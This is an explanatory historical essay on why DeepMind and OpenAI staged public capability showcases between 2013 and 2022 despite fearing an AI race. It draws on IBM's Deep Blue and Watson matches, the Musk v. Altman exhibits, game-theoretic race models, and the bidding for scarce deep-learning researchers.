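# Why AI labs publicized their capabilities despite worries about a race, 2013 to 2022

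## The labs, their showcases and the evidence on their motives

DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, are artificial intelligence labs that became famous between 2013 and 2022, largely by showing the public what their systems could do. Their programs beat champions at board games and video games, predicted the shapes of proteins and wrote prose that readers could mistake for a person's. In the same years, leaders of both labs warned against a competitive race to build powerful AI. For a long time, outsiders had little evidence of why the labs publicized their systems' abilities anyway, apart from the labs' own announcements.

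Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a games programmer and then a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) recalled it as a tiny company in what was then a very unfashionable field. According to Partnership on AI's profile, *DeepMind*, Google bought the company in 2014 and it stayed in London.

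OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was its chief technology officer, and the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever directed its research. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Both labs aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people.

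A capability showcase is a public event, announcement or demonstration meant to show people outside a lab what its AI can do. Examples include live matches, blog posts with sample outputs and websites where anyone can try the system. A technical paper on its own mostly reaches specialists, while a showcase also reaches journalists, investors, officials and potential recruits. Most of a lab's work is never showcased. DeepMind was publishing hundreds of papers a year by 2019, as Hassabis pointed out, but the public heard about only a handful.

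Race dynamics is the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety because each fears being beaten. This pressure can arise even if nobody wants it. A lab that would prefer to spend another year on testing may skip that year if it expects a rival to skip it too.

The main showcases of the period were these:

| Date | Lab | What the lab showed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | DeepMind | A system that learns to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score |
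| March 2016 | DeepMind | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go |
| August 2017 | OpenAI | A bot beats top professionals at the video game Dota 2, one against one |
| December 2017 | DeepMind | AlphaZero masters chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself |
| January 2019 | DeepMind | AlphaStar beats two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II |
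| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 writes fluent passages of text; OpenAI at first holds back the full model |
| April 2019 | OpenAI | OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, five against five |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 picks up new language tasks from a few written examples |
| November 2020 | DeepMind | AlphaFold 2 far outperforms its rivals in a blind test of protein structure prediction |
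| April 2022 | OpenAI | DALL-E 2 makes images from written descriptions |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use |

Six of the first seven are games. None of the last four is.

### The matches IBM staged

IBM had staged two famous contests between a human champion and a machine before either lab did, and its people were fairly open about what the company gained from them.

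In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM still reported gaining more than $250 million in "free favorable advertising" from the match, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, who thought a rematch was inevitable after so much exposure. It took place in Manhattan in May 1997, with a prize fund of $1.1 million, and Deep Blue won 3.5 to 2.5. IBM set up a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300. Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after the computer's first win, though share prices move for many reasons.

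Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive, told shareholders in the company's 1997 annual report that Deep Blue had shown the world a company "energized by tackling 'grand' challenges", with pharmaceuticals, financial modeling and weather forecasting to follow. Michelle Sawatka, who worked on the match for an outside public relations firm, told PR News in *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* that IBM played the match mainly because it expected the interest it got.

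IBM then looked for another contest of the same kind. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the computer scientist David Ferrucci proposed the television quiz *Jeopardy!* to his managers in 2006, and his team spent five years building Watson, a system that could answer the show's questions, which were full of wordplay. In February 2011 Watson finished with $77,147, while the two best players in the show's history finished with $24,000 and $21,600.

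This time IBM's marketers counted the returns. Jim Gargan, a vice president, said that the campaign had produced $260 million in prospective deals, of which IBM had closed $37 million. Chief Marketer's *Watson’s Gig on Jeopardy! Helps IBM Reboot Brand* also reports 34.5 million viewers and $50 million worth of free press coverage. The advertising agency Ogilvy New York (2012), entering the campaign for an award, claimed sales of over a quarter of a billion dollars. That is suspiciously close to Gargan's figure for prospective deals. The deals may have closed in the meantime, or the agency may have exaggerated to help its entry. Either way, IBM could plausibly believe that a televised match was worth the money.

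### Why the labs' conduct is puzzling

IBM had little reason to hesitate. Its agency, Ogilvy, did worry about scaring people, and the award entry mentions HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and the *Terminator* films. Ogilvy responded by telling the story of the engineers, so that viewers would cheer for them. But this worry was only about presentation. If a competitor had built a better quiz machine, IBM would have lost some prestige and perhaps some sales.

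The people at DeepMind and OpenAI thought far more was at stake. In 2017 Hassabis endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stages of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for precautions. Given these concerns, it seems strange that the labs showcased their systems, since a showcase signals to rivals, and to governments and investors who might fund them, that AGI is achievable and perhaps near.

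Publicizing capabilities while worrying about a race was not necessarily hypocritical. Someone can sincerely fear a race and still think that one more match will hardly speed it up, or that the money and staff it brings justify speeding it up. Fear of a race can even be a reason to enter it. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first. (The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.) Evidence is needed to establish which of these motives people acted on, and when.

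### How to infer a motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so one has to judge a suggested motive by what people said, whom they said it to, and how well it fits the details of what they did.

What people wrote privately at the time deserves the most weight as evidence of their motives. OpenAI announced in its founding post that its funders had committed $1 billion. Less than three weeks earlier, Musk had emailed Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He also wrote that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. The public statement may therefore have been sincere, but the reason for choosing $1 billion appears only in the email.

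Private writing is not always candid, however, because most of it is still written for someone else to read. According to documents that GeekWire reviewed, Altman was asking Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for computing power when he told him in an August 2017 email that OpenAI's planned Dota 2 system would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The email is better evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Microsoft than of what he believed.

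Public rationales from the time come next. A company writes them to persuade, but it does so before anyone knows the outcome, and others can hold it to them later. Recollections deserve less trust, since people often remember events as neater than they were and now have a reputation to protect. IBM's account of Deep Blue, for example, has changed over time. In his 1997 letter, Gerstner wrote about how the world saw the company. *Deep Blue*, IBM's present-day history of the machine, covers drug discovery, data mining and financial modeling but does not mention the publicity IBM gained.

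Outsiders' guesses rank last as evidence of the labs' motives. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI had taken up Dota 2 "to show how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. Horvitz's guess is better than most because he knew the field and had recently talked to Brockman, but it is still a guess.

The speaker's interest can change this order. An admission that embarrasses the speaker counts for more than one that flatters. Sawatka's remark about Deep Blue is less of an admission than it sounds, because publicity was her job, and publicists tend to think that publicity was the point. Her remark carries more weight because it agrees with IBM's own boast about free advertising. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *IBM Deep Blue Team* also says that IBM backed the project to promote its image as a technology leader.

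Looking for a single motive is usually a mistake. Feng-hsiung Hsu was building chess machines as a graduate student in 1985, four years before IBM hired him, so he plainly had reasons to want to beat the world champion that had nothing to do with IBM's image. IBM had other reasons for funding the work, and a single match served both. The motives of people in an AI lab are at least as mixed. A lab can also build a system for one reason and announce it for another, so an email about why a project began may not explain why the lab publicized it.

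Each motive can be tested by asking whether the labs would have acted the same way without it. By that test, publicity explains IBM's rematch better than it explains the research. Without IBM's desire for publicity, Hsu would probably still have wanted to build his machine somewhere, with less money, but a rematch in a Manhattan tower with a million-dollar purse is much harder to imagine.

The test can mislead when two motives were each strong enough on their own, because the decision would have been the same without either one, and so neither seems to have mattered. In such cases the details help more than the decision itself. Wanting to know whether a computer can beat Kasparov is a reason to play him, but not to sell tickets to a 500-seat auditorium or to pick one week over another. The labs' choices of date, venue and opponent can likewise reveal a purpose that isn't clear from the fact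 that they held a match.

### The exhibits in Musk v. Altman

An unusual amount of private writing about OpenAI is now public. Musk left the organisation in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money while limiting their returns. Musk sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned the mission he had funded. The case made public emails, text messages, depositions and Brockman's private journal. Heath (2026) describes reading thousands of pages in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI also published further emails in 2024 to defend its conduct.

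Lawyers and litigants chose these documents to help them win. GeekWire calls the set that Musk filed in January 2026 a "partial record selected to support his claims". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's lawyers complained that his side had picked damaging lines from hundreds of pages of Brockman's reflections. OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), but it chose those too, and one of them has a gap in the middle.

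Musk's filing quoted a November 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI professed commitment to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie". The quotation ends there, but in OpenAI's longer version the next lines turn to fundraising, and Brockman offers a hypothesis: "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". He meant two demonstrations then in preparation, a robot hand and the full five-a-side game of Dota 2, and he went on to put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million. The filing therefore left out the entry's most relevant line on why OpenAI staged demonstrations. That line is fairly trustworthy, because Musk and OpenAI were quarrelling about the nonprofit and neither had an obvious reason to plant a remark about demonstrations.

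The subject of the lawsuit also skews the record. Both sides wanted documents about money, control and promises to donors, so the exhibits probably make money look like a bigger part of OpenAI's thinking than it was. A memo on whether beating Dota champions would spur on Google would have helped neither side much and might never have been released, so the absence of one from the exhibits is weak evidence that nobody worried about this. Many of the published emails also have passages blacked out.

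The trial did not settle whose reading of the documents was right. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury never ruled on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

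DeepMind was not a party to the case, and no lawsuit has made its email public in the same way. Much of the inside evidence about it is later recollection. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as accounts from rivals and from his co-founder Suleyman, by then estranged from him. The exhibits often mention DeepMind, but they record competitors' views of it. Musk's statement in February 2016 that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" is good evidence of his own state of mind but almost no evidence of what Hassabis intended.

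## The case for keeping new capabilities quiet

People at a lab who fear a race can tell outsiders less about their progress, on the grounds that a showcase may attract new competitors and help existing ones catch up. That would leave everyone less time to work out how to make powerful systems safe. A showcase can have these effects even if the lab releases no code. For example, companies considering heavy spending on machine learning could not be sure that its methods would soon beat a top Go player until March 2016, when newspapers reported AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol.

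### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry about racing into a mathematical model two months before DeepMind showed its Atari system. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

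Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Team A has a capability of 0.9, Team B has 0.6, and both know it. If A chooses a safety level of s, the safest B can be and still win is just under s − 0.3, which is also B's expected payoff from winning. If B lets A win instead, B's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. B therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − 0.3 is no larger than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3/e. A wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = 0.3/e. In general, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

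With e = 1, A's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If A were more careful and chose 0.5, B could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would do so because it places no value on A's success. With e = 0.5, A's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If B then catches up to 0.8 while e stays at 0.5, A's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%, although A's technology is no worse than before. A showcase that helps rivals catch up increases the risk of disaster in this way.

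### When knowing about rivals raises the danger

A showcase might also do harm, even if it helps no one catch up, by revealing where the teams stand. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when µ is high, capability matters more than recklessness.

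For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If labs already know their own strength, publicity moves them from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. This raises the danger when skill matters a lot (µ = 2). When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts corners if another is close behind. With a wide range of capabilities, two teams are more likely to be close at the top than all teams are to be weak. In the bottom row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, publicity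 makes the race safer.

In every row, the safest case is the one where teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. On this view, an early demonstration could be harmful because every lab, including the one that staged it, would learn which methods worked.

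New competitors also increase the danger. With e and µ both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states instead of several labs and included chance, so that a lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". A state with a lead of 0.3 wins about 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, publicity mainly shows states that are far apart how large the gap is, and they compete less.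 They gave the atomic bomb as an example of the effect of uncertainty. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. This suggests that publicity did less harm in the mid-2010s, when nobody knew which approach would lead to AGI, than later, when labs were building larger and larger versions of the same kind of language model.

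### Openness about what?

Publishing code, publishing a paper and staging a match give rivals different things. Bostrom treated them separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thanked DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for comments and discussion, so they very probably knew the argument.

Bostrom's main concern was openness about science and source code. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the race becomes closer and the leader may be unable to pause. Suppose making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A lab with a one-year lead can do that work, but a lab with a one-month lead would have to let someone less careful go first to do the same. A narrow lead also makes it harder to take precautions that make a system slower or weaker.

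He thought openness about safety methods was "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

Bostrom was undecided about disclosing capabilities, which is what a showcase does. If people can see what AI can do and where it is heading, governments and others can prepare, and more money may go into safety when it is needed. But he also cited his model with Armstrong and Shulman, in which revealing capabilities worsens the race "even if it reveals no information that helps AI design". He mentioned that some might prefer to disclose capabilities to chosen audiences. This option is a strong argument for keeping quiet in public, since a lab that wants to alert officials can brief them without inviting the press.

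Bostrom also saw that timing matters. If advanced AI was far off, most of what labs published would have spread anyway before it became dangerous, so a lab could start out open and become more secretive later. Sutskever had taken a similar view in a January 2016 email to OpenAI's other leaders. But openness that a lab can end whenever it likes will not reassure rivals. Early showcases may also have more lasting effects than early papers, because the companies and investors that a famous match drew into the field may still be there a decade later, when a technique from 2016 may be obsolete.

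Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about how open AI research should be, and thought that people were right to fear the concentration of power over AGI. Outsiders are less likely to notice such a concentration if a lab keeps its progress secret.

### Could a showcase discourage rivals?

Some economists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about research races, that a leader may reveal its progress to make followers give up. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models two firms developing competing products. The leader has finished its research and knows how promising the results are. It chooses whether to abandon the project or pay to develop the product, and can reveal its results before the follower makes the same choice.

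Revealing new capabilities shows that the leader intends to keep competing, since a firm about to quit would gain nothing by doing so. A follower who does not want to share the market may then drop out. But the follower can also use what the leader reveals to improve its own results. If the leader's results score 0.8, the follower's score 0.3 and 40% of the difference leaks, the follower moves up to 0.5.

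Disclosure always deters the follower when development is expensive. When development is cheap and competition is not too strong, nothing deters the follower, so the leader keeps quiet. When the cost is intermediate and competition is weak, the leader may reveal good results but hide very good ones, which would help the follower too much. If competition is strong, the follower already assumes that the leader will continue, so the leader gains nothing by revealing its work. Gill suggested that Boeing may have been trying to deter rivals when it publicized its Dreamliner aircraft years before it was due to enter service.

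A showcase might therefore have calmed the race if smaller labs saw AlphaGo and decided that they could not compete. But a single impressive result from another lab was unlikely to make Google, Facebook or Microsoft stop, because they were rich and had many uses for machine learning short of AGI. DeepMind also did not need a Go match to convince people that Google was serious about AI. Deterrence makes more sense for OpenAI, which was new and which others might well have doubted would last, though any rivals it scared off were probably start-ups rather than Google.

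The effect of an announcement also depends on who hears it. In Gill's model, both firms are already in the race and nobody else can join, but a televised match reaches people who had never thought of joining. If they doubted that the technology was feasible, they learn from news of a success that it is, and also who is ahead. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) analyses a race in which feasibility is uncertain, and finds that firms announce a success if it comes early enough and otherwise suppress it. A rival who is close behind may react differently from one who has barely started. In a model by Gordon that Gill mentions, no technical knowledge leaks, but the news can still spur on a rival who has already reached the same stage.

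Rivals who fall behind may also take risks instead of quitting. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a bigger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this worry some support. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they were playing a simplified game and company directors might behave differently.

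Successful deterrence makes the world safer only if the lab left in the lead is careful. The leader in Gill's model cares about profit, so the model does not show whether deterrence improves safety.

Researchers disagree about how much showcases affected rivals' spending. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when a company announces a breakthrough, its competitors come under pressure to respond with their own releases, often cutting safety evaluations short. Bostrom expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development, although he was thinking mainly of code and research. The effect is hard to isolate because companies that raised their AI budgets after a famous result such as AlphaGo's had also seen cheaper computing, a stream of published papers and profitable uses for the technology, and might have raised their budgets anyway.

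### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI accepted much of the case for silence in its April 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Because OpenAI feared a race late in AGI development, it could consistently think that demonstrating its capabilities publicly in 2018 did little harm.

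In the Armstrong model, this is a promise to bring e close to 0. If OpenAI did not mind who won, the leader could afford to be careful even with OpenAI right behind it. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were value-aligned and would settle the details case by case, so a rival could not safely rely on the promise. OpenAI would also need to know how close the rival was. If every lab kept its capabilities secret, nobody could tell when the promise applied. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

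The charter also gives a reason to compete. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and that it expected to need substantial resources. The argument has some merit, since if others are going to build AGI anyway, people with no advanced systems of their own may have little say in how it happens. But staying at the front adds another strong competitor to the race, and it takes money and staff, which showcases can help attract. Any lab that trusts its own intentions can make the same argument, and Bostrom had warned that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

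OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice on science and safety methods. However, the charter does not mention matches, demonstrations or announcements, so OpenAI could publish fewer technical details and show off more of what its systems could do without breaking any commitment.

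### Trust between labs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three people at OpenAI, looked at how competing labs could avoid cutting corners on safety. It described safety as a collective action problem, in which labs that each look after their own interests can all end up worse off.

Whether a lab is careful depends on what it stands to gain and how far it trusts the others. Suppose that a lab values mutual caution at 4, being the only careful lab at 0, being the only careless one at 3, and mutual carelessness at 1. The lab then expects to do better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful too. If the reward for being the only careless lab rises to 3.5, that threshold becomes 67%. Askell and colleagues argued that a close race raises this reward, because a lab gains more by cutting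 corners when doing so might put it in front. A showcase that narrows a lead would therefore make cooperation harder.

They did not recommend secrecy, though, since labs cannot trust each other without information. They thought full openness was rarely called for, and suggested that labs explain their decisions about releasing systems, allow outsiders to visit, and open individual systems to detailed scrutiny. A public match shows rivals how strong a system is, but not how carefully its developers tested it or what they would do if they were losing the race.

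Askell and colleagues also doubted that coming first is worth a great deal, which most arguments for silence assume. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and sometimes they do better as a result. If that is true of AI, labs have less reason to cut corners when a rival shows that it is ahead.

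## Showcases as a way to recruit researchers

A lab needs good researchers to stay at the front of its field, and in the early 2010s very few people knew how to do deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. According to one explanation, this shortage led labs to show off their systems mainly to recruit the best researchers, and they accepted any encouragement this gave to rivals as a side effect.

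### A market with about fifty experts

In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognized flowers, dogs and cars in photographs with surprising accuracy. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the bidding that followed. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to join it. Hinton, who had no idea how much they were worth, turned Baidu down and held an auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out. Microsoft dropped out when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and dropped out again, leaving Baidu and Google. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, although the bids were still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

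Google paid nearly $15 million per person for a company that consisted of three people and their research. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). A single published result had set off the bidding, but the three did not simply take the highest price. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's, and said that the prospect attracted Hinton.

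Norvig was speaking to MIT Technology Review for its 2014 article *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in the field, many of them still students. About a dozen worked at DeepMind, and he thought this was the main reason Google had just bought the company. Microsoft's head of research compared the experts' salaries to those of first-year NFL quarterbacks.

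Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited in person at NIPS, one of the two leading machine learning conferences, in December 2013. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Yann LeCun of New York University had just announced that he would run Facebook's new AI lab, in a post that ended "And we are hiring!" Zuckerberg answered questions at a workshop during the conference. He also gave a small reception for leading researchers and spent the rest of his time recruiting, according to The Conversation.

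Some of the researchers Zuckerberg had come to impress disliked his visit. In *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), the researcher Alex Rubinsteyn and a co-author complained about armed guards at the door and rumors of secret acquisitions. One organizer replied that Zuckerberg had directly affected only two of the 35 workshops. Max Welling, one of the conference's two chairs, found the visit "super exciting". According to Welling, Zuckerberg also used the recruiting trip to announce that Facebook had built the best face recognition system ever, in under three months.

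The shortage outlasted the first rush. In 2018 Element AI, a Canadian lab, estimated that 22,000 people could do serious AI research, about twice as many as a year earlier. Its definition was evidently much looser than Bengio's, so the two estimates cover different groups. Pay still stayed high. Feldman (2017), summarizing a New York Times report, wrote that AI specialists, including new PhDs, typically earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and that DeepMind's 400 staff earned an average of $345,000.

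### Bidding for OpenAI's first researchers

OpenAI began recruiting as a nonprofit, so it had no shares of its own to offer. In November 2015, it sent its first offer letters, offering $175,000 a year plus a small stake in the start-ups Y Combinator was funding.

On December 11, a few hours before the public announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the new lab. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. This account comes only from OpenAI's side, and Altman was repeating what someone had told him.

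In February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk a list of what other companies were paying, next to OpenAI's own terms. That email and the others quoted here are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

| Employer | Pay or offer | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $250,000 a year in total | John Schulman, who thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Facebook | About $1.25 million a year, offered verbally | Wojciech Zaremba |
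| Facebook | $800,000 a year, much of it in stock | Andrew Tulloch |
| Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year | Ian Goodfellow |
| Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock as well | Several people |
| OpenAI | $275,000 a year and 0.25% of Y Combinator stock | Founding team |
| OpenAI | $175,000 a year and a bonus of about $125,000 | New hires |

DeepMind's offer was the lowest from any rival, which is surprising given Altman's warning, though Schulman may have received it before any counteroffers. Brockman asked whether OpenAI should keep its terms. Musk told him to offer more, because without the world's best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

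OpenAI's tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, suggest that Brockman's figures were accurate and that OpenAI took Musk's advice. Schulman earned exactly $275,000 in 2016. Sutskever earned $1.9 million, and Goodfellow earned $808,243, although he joined only in March. These sums include signing bonuses, according to Metz's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (2018). Siviq, a website that breaks down such filings, lists Goodfellow's base pay as $208,243. The remaining $600,000 equals the value of the stock Google had been giving him each year, so OpenAI had apparently matched it. He returned to Google after 11 months.

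Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times the one he accepted, and that others had done the same. OpenAI's ideals seem to have helped it hire some people for less than they could have earned elsewhere, but it still had to pay them a great deal.

### What the founders wrote about publicity

Brockman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's founding announcement in November 2015. Brockman thought the message most needed to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk preferred to address the general public and link to a longer version for recruits, because he saw a lot of value in having people root for OpenAI. Sixteen days later, Musk wrote to Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and he doubted Brockman fully understood this.

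This is unfair to Brockman, who had made much the same point first. Musk's "whole point" was also an overstatement, since he had recently wanted the announcement to win over the public as well. But he was writing privately to a colleague while redrafting the text, and his new opening reads like a job advertisement. In it, he admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer and said he hoped that the goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field". This is strong evidence that hiring was the announcement's main purpose, but weaker evidence about showcases, because OpenAI had no system to show in December 2015.

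A few weeks later, someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that giving away AI technology might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that if AI improved very suddenly, openness could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system, so he thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup."

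OpenAI gave outsiders different reasons. In its application for tax exemption, it said it intended to make its research freely available to the public, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI wrote in its 2016 tax filing that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact checker in March 2016, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best for the world in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. He acknowledged that the policy was likely to change but did not mention recruiting.

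Sutskever's remark is more credible because it is slightly embarrassing and because OpenAI released the email for a different reason. OpenAI published it in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, according to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). But Sutskever was writing about sharing research, which a lab can do without staging a showcase.

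Musk came closest to asking for a showcase on February 19, 2016, the month before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when he wrote that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months "to show that we are for real". The result could be fairly modest, as long as "key talent around the world" noticed it. Sutskever replied that OpenAI's existing team was good enough to achieve a "conventionally significant" result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be harder and take longer.

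No public match followed within the nine months. In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI listed as accomplishments a test version of OpenAI Gym (a toolkit for researchers who train systems by trial and error), nearly half a dozen papers and a conference it had organized. These might well have impressed researchers, but hardly anyone else would have noticed them. OpenAI's first big showcase, the one-on-one Dota 2 match, came 18 months after Musk's email. He may still have had recruits in mind by then, but the email alone is not enough to explain the match.

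### Why a showcase might attract researchers

Scientists often accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, which builds their reputation and makes it easier to find their next job. Comparing different people can hide this trade-off, because the most able scientists may get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) therefore compared job offers made to the same person, using postdoctoral biologists who each had several. Companies that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but disappeared when he compared offers across different people.

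If AI researchers have similar tastes, openness could save a lab a lot of money. LeCun thought labs needed it regardless of any savings. In *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, he said that attracting top talent requires ambitious long-term goals, some freedom for staff and being "very open about your research".

But Google and Facebook also let their researchers publish, so openness could not give OpenAI an advantage over them. Tulloch would have had to give up more than 60% of his Facebook pay to join OpenAI as an ordinary new hire, far more than Stern's 25%. A lab in that position needed to offer something its rivals lacked, or at least convince people that it did.

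A showcase can help a lab recruit by giving researchers evidence of things they would otherwise have to take on trust, such as the quality of its staff. Chris Nicholson, who ran the start-up Skymind, told Metz that a company hiring a star was also "hiring everyone they attract". A famous result can make stars of people who were previously unknown.

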